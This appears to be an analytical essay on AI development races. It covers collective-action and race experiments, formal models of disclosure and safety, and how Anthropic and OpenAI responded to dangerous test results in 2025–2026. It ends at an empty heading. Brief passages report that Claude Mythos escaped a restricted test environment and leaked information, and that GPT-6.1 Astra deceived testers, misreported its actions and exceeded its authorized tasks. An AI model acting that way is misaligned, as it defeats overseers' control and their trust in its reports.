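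A real warning may also reveal that the danger is nearer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports a larger experiment on this kind of bad news, with 750 participants in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens. The warned groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was really between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

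Groups that received either warning contributed significantly more than groups that had the original range throughout, so they were more likely to pass the 100 tokens they had first aimed for. But only 28% of the groups that received the less precise warning and 36% of those that received the more precise one reached the new level of 150. By comparison, 64% of the groups that knew from the start that they needed 150 succeeded, as did 28% of those that faced a range of 100 to 200 throughout. Each condition had 25 groups, so the two warnings differed by only two successful groups, which is weak evidence that precision helped.

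The warned groups had little margin for error. They had contributed about 60 tokens in the first half, roughly the cooperative prediction for the old range. To reach 150 they needed another 90, and five players could contribute at most 100 in the remaining rounds. If one player gave nothing from then on, the other four could not make up the difference. A warning can therefore be accurate, be believed and make most people act, yet still come too late. Late warnings are a similar problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the leader in that model would rather keep racing, while most players in the experiment did try to catch up.

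Uncertainty about the threshold reduced contributions only when the average threshold was 150, which required players to give up three-quarters of their tokens. Groups that faced a threshold between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Uncertainty may therefore weaken restraint mainly when restraint requires a large sacrifice. An uncertain threshold also seems to produce more cooperation than no threshold, as it did in an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues cite.

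Intermediate targets might help groups avoid leaving too much to the end. Hurlstone and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game. This modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which non-binding pledges greatly improved cooperation between rich and poor players. Players knew the final threshold in both games, which may be why the pledges in the second helped more than they did in Magdeburg, where groups were unsure of the threshold.

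### A race between two companies

In the climate games, people hold back by paying into a common fund, and there is no winner. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something closer to competition between AI developers. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

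Unsafe development put only the player who chose it at risk. A winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players could see their current risk on screen throughout.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe almost equally often, 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The analysis covered 338 participants across all three versions. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble also did not predict how they played.

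Yet the change in risk greatly changed what players stood to lose. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe each earn 59 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 units when the maximum risk is 60%, but only about 7 when it is 90%. An occasional Unsafe move can still make sense at 90%, because against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race and carries only a 10% chance of a setback. But Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, among four simple strategies, the best at 60% start with an Unsafe move, while at 90% the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Self-interested players should therefore have changed their approach, but on average the participants didn't.

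Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a 10% maximum after seeing the first results, because their revised model predicted a clearer contrast at low risk. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in the other two. This suggests that people distinguish a small risk from a large one, but not a large risk from a very large one. The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. The three versions ran at different times with different mixes of people. In the 10% version, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. In a more detailed analysis that accounted for nationality, age and sex, the stated risk no longer significantly predicted how people played.

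The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe as after the opponent had chosen Safe, so a cautious competitor may have some influence on its rival. These findings are exploratory, and they don't prove that one player's move caused the next, because each move depends on everything that happened before it.

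The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is small and in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

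### The same race played by language models

A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), replaced the human players with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, each model's average rate of Unsafe choices fell between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), compared with 56% for people.

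The models also responded very differently to the stated risk. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe at each maximum risk, to the nearest percentage point. It also shows the human rates and the prediction of an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
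| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5-nano played cautiously at every level of risk, while the three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, as the evolutionary model predicts. People's choices were far from that prediction. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their model to the human data only by assuming that success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so the fit does little to explain why people behaved as they did.

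The wording of the prompt often affected the models more than the danger did. In some prompts, Pham and colleagues included a sentence describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played.

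The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as responses to danger. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In a related test, showing players the correct arithmetic for each possible move raised the rate of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap. Each model also played only ten races at each risk level. These results are a warning against using language models to predict how people would behave in an AI race, and they don't show how a company would act if it left such decisions to an AI system.

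### From volunteers to AI developers

Players in all of these experiments had good reason to trust the number they were given, because the researchers set the threshold or the risk themselves. In most cases, the researchers also checked that players understood the rules before they began. AI developers, by contrast, have to work with disputed estimates from tests that can miss things. The experiments therefore test only whether believing an estimate changes the decision, not whether the danger can be measured or the estimate will be believed. It is discouraging that even under these conditions, believing the estimate often did not change what players decided.

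The stakes in the experiments were small. Students in Magdeburg had any losses in the game deducted from €20, and online players competed for £2. A developer's leaders may be competing for a fortune, and they also risk a catastrophe that no experiment could reproduce. Larger stakes could make people think harder about the difference between a 60% risk and a 90% one, which volunteers with two minutes for each move may have ignored. They could also make the prize harder to give up. Company leaders have advisers to do the calculations, but unlike the volunteers, they answer to investors.

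In the AI race game, a player who always chose Safe could not suffer a setback, whatever the opponent did, which should have favoured restraint. In a race where one company's failure would harm everyone, a developer that stops alone may get no such protection. People did not become more careful when the risk rose from 60% to 90%, even though they could avoid it by themselves, so there is little reason to expect a similar warning to work better when they can't. On the other hand, they were gambling only with their own money. Some people who would accept a 90% risk to themselves would refuse to impose it on others, and the experiment did not give them that choice.

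The climate games do have a shared catastrophe, but they may make cooperation look easier than it would be among AI developers. Contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one, which is impossible in Polborn's model of dangerous technologies. The experiments also left out much of what governments and companies could use to support restraint. Pledges in the climate games were not binding, the two companies in the race could not negotiate, and no outside authority could inspect players or punish them for breaking promises.

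## Can a report of danger also make rivals race harder?

The players in those experiments learned how dangerous the game was, but not how strong their rivals were. A developer that publishes a test of its system's dangerous capabilities also shows competitors how far ahead it is. A test showing that the system can break into computer networks may make a defence ministry want a similar one, as well as making a regulator want to restrict it.

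Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led to both restraint and a call to compete. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found a 16-year-old flaw in the FFmpeg media library by itself. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and let selected organisations use a limited version for defence through Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the model's potential for cyberattacks drove the White House to create what was in effect a compulsory approval system for frontier models. In Beijing, a cybersecurity company's founder described Mythos as a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China needed its own.

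### What happens when rivals learn each other's strength

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system. The race works like this:

1. Each state has a research capability, x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
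2. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s.
3. State 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race.
4. The winner's technology works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms both states equally.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is the "enmity" between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

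Decisiveness, m, measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 73% when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was within reach.

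The table shows the results of the model's equations when both states know each other's capabilities and enmity is 0.9, meaning that each state values its rival's success a tenth as much as its own.

| Capabilities | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both choose safety of 0.44; 56% risk of disaster | Both choose 0.22; 78% risk |
| One state ahead by 1 | Leader chooses 1, laggard 0.34; 10% risk | Leader chooses 0.99, laggard 0.21; 9% risk |

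Evenly matched rivals cut safety drastically, especially when small leads matter a lot. A state that is far ahead can take nearly every precaution and still probably win. In this example the laggard doesn't become more careful, and the race is safer only because the leader usually wins. When enmity is lower, a distant laggard also takes more precautions. With enmity of 0.3 and m = 10, it chooses safety of 0.80, compared with 0.67 against an equal rival.

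If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state is careful because it expects to win, and a weak one takes risks because it expects to be behind. Revealing capabilities can therefore make a race safer if the states turn out to be far apart, but if two strong states learn that they are nearly level, both cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the change from safer to riskier occurs at m = 6.

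The paper illustrates both effects with historical cases. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals into a race.

Secrecy had the opposite effect on long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States built most of its missiles after learning the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, which makes this explanation less convincing.

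### Why an earlier model was more pessimistic

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI teams that face the same choice between speed and safety. The main difference is that the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins, which is equivalent to setting m to infinity. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At the highest enmity, which is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster, and two equally capable teams take no precautions.

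Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak winners, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. Close races, which are the source of danger under public information, are more common. The two teams have a 19% chance of being within a tenth of the range of each other, but only a 1% chance of both falling in the bottom tenth. The right-hand column shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also note. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability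 matters little compared with cutting corners.

The more pessimistic result comes from assuming that the best score always wins. Two evenly matched teams then have the strongest possible reason to cut safety, because even the smallest advantage decides the race. They gain less from cutting it when luck also matters, as in the later model. In both models, the race is never more dangerous when teams don't know their own capability than when each knows its own privately. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to this kind of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Capability tests have since given developers a much better idea of where they stand.

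Frontier AI in 2026 seems closer to the case in which publication is risky. The leading companies are close to one another, and Amodei called a six-week delay significant, which suggests he thinks small leads matter. But Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and nobody knows whether the AI race is such a case.

### Learning about a rival is not learning about the danger

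Neither model varies what the players know about danger. Everyone knows from the start that a winner with safety s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose a test showed that the chance of avoiding disaster was half what people had thought at every level of safety, so that even a perfectly careful winner would cause a disaster half the time. Every expected payoff in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model would halve, so each state would choose the same safety as before. States in the model also can't leave the race, so it can't show whether such news would make them stop.

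The simple threshold games discussed earlier have the opposite limitation, because in them news of danger changes what rivals believe about the risk of catastrophe but not about their relative strength. A report on offensive cyber ability can change both beliefs. It might persuade a government that racing is more dangerous than it had thought and that its rival is close enough to be worth chasing.

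### Has anyone cited a warning as a reason to speed up?

The clearest case is the Beijing speech reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, told a conference in June that Mythos had made finding software flaws a hundred times faster and had put cyberattacks within many more people's reach. He called this a "terrifying change" and concluded that China had to build an equivalent. He said it would deter China's rivals much as nuclear-armed states deter one another. Zhou runs a cybersecurity business, so he also had a commercial reason to want the investment.

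European officials drew a similar conclusion. Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos*, a Bulgarian article based on Politico's reporting, describes senior officials and industry figures who wanted Europe to develop its own hacking AI urgently in response to Mythos. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted to speed up work on a home-grown AI system for cyber defence, to avoid depending on companies such as Anthropic.

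Cybersecitalia's *Cybersicurezza UE, Virkkunen* cites a Bloomberg report that the French developer Mistral had begun work on a cybersecurity model as a European answer to Mythos. Yet The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that Mensch told a French inquiry his company's existing models could find the same flaws. If he was right, Anthropic's announcement made its lead look larger than it was.

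Other statements from 2026 show alarm or competition without linking the two. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure. Chen did so in an article about AI security, and his warning was not a call to build faster. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, promised in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. His promise shows that Mythos had become a target, but not that its danger was the reason. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* quotes a White House spokesperson on "doubling down on innovation to widen the gap" with other countries, but this was a general statement about American policy.

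Even the explicit cases don't prove that the warning sped anything up. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the head of Germany's information security agency thought Chinese companies might already be close to similar systems. Some of this work would surely have happened anyway. These cases also don't show any developer cutting safety, which is what makes the races in the two models more dangerous. A country that builds its own system for finding flaws may also use it to repair them.

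Restricting access to a dangerous model can give outsiders another reason to build one, because they face the threat but cannot use the model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and Zhou objected that American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even look at it. In June, the US government also suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a model based on Mythos. Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that such decisions show why Europe must be able to build AI as well as regulate it.

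A rival may also mistake an impressive result, published as a warning, for a sign that a race has begun. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such perceptions can be self-fulfilling.

### Could a developer publish the danger without the lead?

A warning is hard to separate from evidence of capability when the capability itself is the danger. A report that a model can break into well-defended networks will interest anyone who wants to break into them. Findings about control are easier to separate. Anthropic also disclosed in its announcement that Mythos had escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Rivals have little reason to want that behaviour in their own models and good reason to check for it.

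An independent tester could report that at least one frontier system had passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, without naming the developer or publishing the system's score. But there are only a few companies at the frontier, so rivals could often guess which one it was. The tester could instead wait until several developers had reached the same level, so that the result would no longer reveal that one of them was ahead, but the warning might then come too late to prevent much of the harm.

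Each of these methods also makes the claim harder to check. Outsiders can't repeat a test without knowing which system was tested and what tasks it performed. A rival government might suspect that the report exaggerated the danger to slow its rivals down, and customers might suspect that the report was advertising.

Secrecy also makes agreements harder to keep. Armstrong and colleagues recommend secrecy in some races, but concede that it can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress weakens restraint because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

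Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms whose decision to stop is permanent. If rivals take too long to notice that a firm has stopped, both may race until disaster. But some added transparency can backfire when firms only partly trust each other, because each may keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection restores the incentive to stop. In this model, too, the firms already know how risky each level of technology is, so transparency reveals only what the rival is doing.

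Another approach is to publish everything but make a lead less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. When enmity is at its maximum, a leading firm that is ahead by 0.3 chooses safety of 0.3. If every firm has promised to donate half of any enormous profits, and values donated money 60% as highly as its own, the leader's safety rises to 0.48. In the paper's model, firms have more reason to join such a pledge when the competition is more dangerous. The pledge works only if firms expect the winner to honour it, and a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to refuse.

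## What have AI developers done when their own tests showed danger?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published promises about what they will do if their own tests show that a model is dangerous. Since 2025, when tests have shown danger, they have mostly added safeguards or limited who can use the model. They have held back finished models less often, and in the clearest case the model was also worse at following users' instructions. Over the same period, both companies gave themselves more freedom to continue if their competitors do.

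### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around if-then commitments in September 2023. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to meet stricter requirements called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights. When Anthropic announced the policy's third version, it explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away (Anthropic, 2026).

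According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. A dangerous test result alone did not require a pause, and the company could continue if its filters and security were ready.

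A developer's response depends heavily on how it treats an unclear result. Suppose a model answers most test questions about pathogens correctly, but nobody knows whether it would help a terrorist in a laboratory. The company can carry on as before if its policy requires proof of danger, but it must add safeguards if the policy requires proof of safety. Anthropic moved towards requiring proof of safety in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold for added safeguards. This put the burden of proof on the developer, but it also left more to the developer's judgement, because no fixed score decided whether a model passed.

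OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and the Critical one extremely high, and said it was very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

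At both companies, executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's leaders, makes recommendations, but The Decoder reports that management has the final say. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

Anthropic's internal experts write a risk report, other staff review it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems already pose. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve.

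### How the promises came to depend on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain on the more protective side. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Its conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

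Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide set alone. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on where its competitors are:

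| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay as needed until it can |
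| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, which is the one left when none of its promises apply, and it looks much like the present. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant.

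The promises to delay also apply only to models above a high threshold. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Models may reach that threshold soon. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This estimate differs from Anthropic's threshold because it covers one company, starts from a later baseline and does not attribute all of the speed-up to AI.

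In terms of the earlier games, Anthropic has promised to give up a lead if it has one, and to cooperate in a stag hunt if everyone else does. But its policy requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. That standard requires much more trust than the worked example did when the risk from racing was high.

Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July and still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

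### Anthropic's reasons and the replies to them

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

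The week after the policy changed, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. This shows how quickly a rival can step in, but the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, so it doesn't show what rivals do when a company pauses development.

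Anthropic also says that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case.

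Ambiguous test results explain well why the thresholds did not convince outsiders, but they are a weaker reason for dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic says it took precautions when results were ambiguous, so ambiguity had not stopped it from acting.

A stronger reason is that a single company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the higher safety levels would call for. Anthropic cites a RAND Corporation report that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised not to go past a certain capability without such security would have had to stop there. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

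Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the race they cite. He told Axios that they had spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic answers that it does advocate regulation, but that the American government came to prioritise competitiveness over safety. Both claims can be true, because Tegmark is talking about the whole industry over many years.

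A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues for continuing, using illustrative figures. If you think AI has about an 80% chance of going well when your company builds it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, dropping out is a bad bet. The argument works only if a company judges its own safety correctly, and every company in the race can make the same argument about itself. In Tan's model, players' belief that they are safer than their rivals makes them deploy sooner as the possible catastrophe gets worse. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor how he would find out if it couldn't.

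Around 1 December 2026, OpenAI proposed applying such conditions across the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI argues that common standards would let development continue without penalising companies that take more precautions. It complained that its own training pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

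The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.

### What the companies did

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that its models couldn't help someone make a biological weapon, though its tests had not proved that they could. It kept offering the models and used classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the models' answers. Anthropic says it developed more sophisticated classifiers to comply with its safety policy, and that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

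This is good evidence that an if-then commitment changed what Anthropic did, because the company had written down the requirement before it had the model. It might have built some filters anyway to protect its reputation. Other developers later adopted similar filters, which Anthropic counts as a success of its policy.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. Each designation called for stronger safeguards before release but did not require the company to stop.

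In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. By June it had released the related Fable 5. thezvi writes in *AI #173* that the White House then used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5, after learning of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's Amodei had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, so the developer and the government knew about the same flaw but disagreed about whether it justified a shutdown.

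In August 2026, in its most serious cyber finding, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to revise its safety framework and added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

In early September OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical. With the right tools, it could find new security flaws and work out how to attack protected systems without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI released it anyway, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities. This is consistent with the framework, which calls for safeguards at every stage after a Critical finding but doesn't forbid release.

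On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the launch of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

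OpenAI kept working on the underlying model and soon afterwards released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. On 18 November, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

Anthropic paused general releases in November after finding that its misuse classifiers were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The disappointing result therefore came from a test of the safeguards, not only from a test of what the models could do. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The six-week delay to its next model was a separate decision and affected pretraining, the first stage of training.

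| Decision | What the developer found | What it did | How long it lasted | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, May 2025 | It could not rule out help with biological weapons | Added safeguards | Still in force in 2026 | Some added similar filters |
| OpenAI's High levels, July 2025 and February 2026 | Models needed precautions for biology, then for cybersecurity | Added safeguards | As long as the models are on offer | Release went ahead |
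| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find serious software flaws by itself | Limited access | About two months, until a related model came out | OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | Added safeguards and limited access | Some weeks before release, with restrictions afterwards | Anthropic kept updating Mythos and Fable |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Delayed release | At least seven weeks | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
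| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers were below standard | Delayed release | Until the classifiers improve | Google released the last of the four |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Alignment and security were below a new standard | Delayed training | At least six weeks | Google released the last of the four |

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals, dates all four of Google's releases between mid-October and 18 November. Google may not have been responding to the delays, but its releases show that a company that waits can expect its competitors to bring out new models within weeks.

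Meta has also said that it delayed a model called Muse. Such a statement is weak evidence of restraint unless the company reveals what its tests found and when it had planned to release the model.

### Why findings of danger mostly lead to safeguards

In these cases, developers who found that a model was dangerously capable usually added protections or chose its users more carefully. That is mostly what they had promised to do, so a release after a warning is not necessarily a broken commitment. The if-then policies are based on the view that good enough safeguards can make a dangerous capability acceptable.

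Safeguards also allow a company to keep selling its product. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to think that releasing a model with safeguards may be less risky than it sounds. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's own servers, the company can withdraw it after small-scale misuse and before large-scale misuse. This works less well if somebody steals the weights, and it doesn't help with a model that is dangerous inside the company.

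Developers that add safeguards instead of pausing can still give up a lot of computing capacity, though. If OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead applied to all its computing, the company would lose about a sixth of its capacity for other work, equivalent to about 61 days a year. That is more than the 42 days by which Anthropic delayed its next training run. The comparison is rough, since the overhead probably doesn't apply to everything OpenAI does, and Anthropic could use its computers for other things during the delay.

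Delaying a release can also leave a lot of danger in place. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, citing Axios, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sell. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe.

### The best evidence of real restraint

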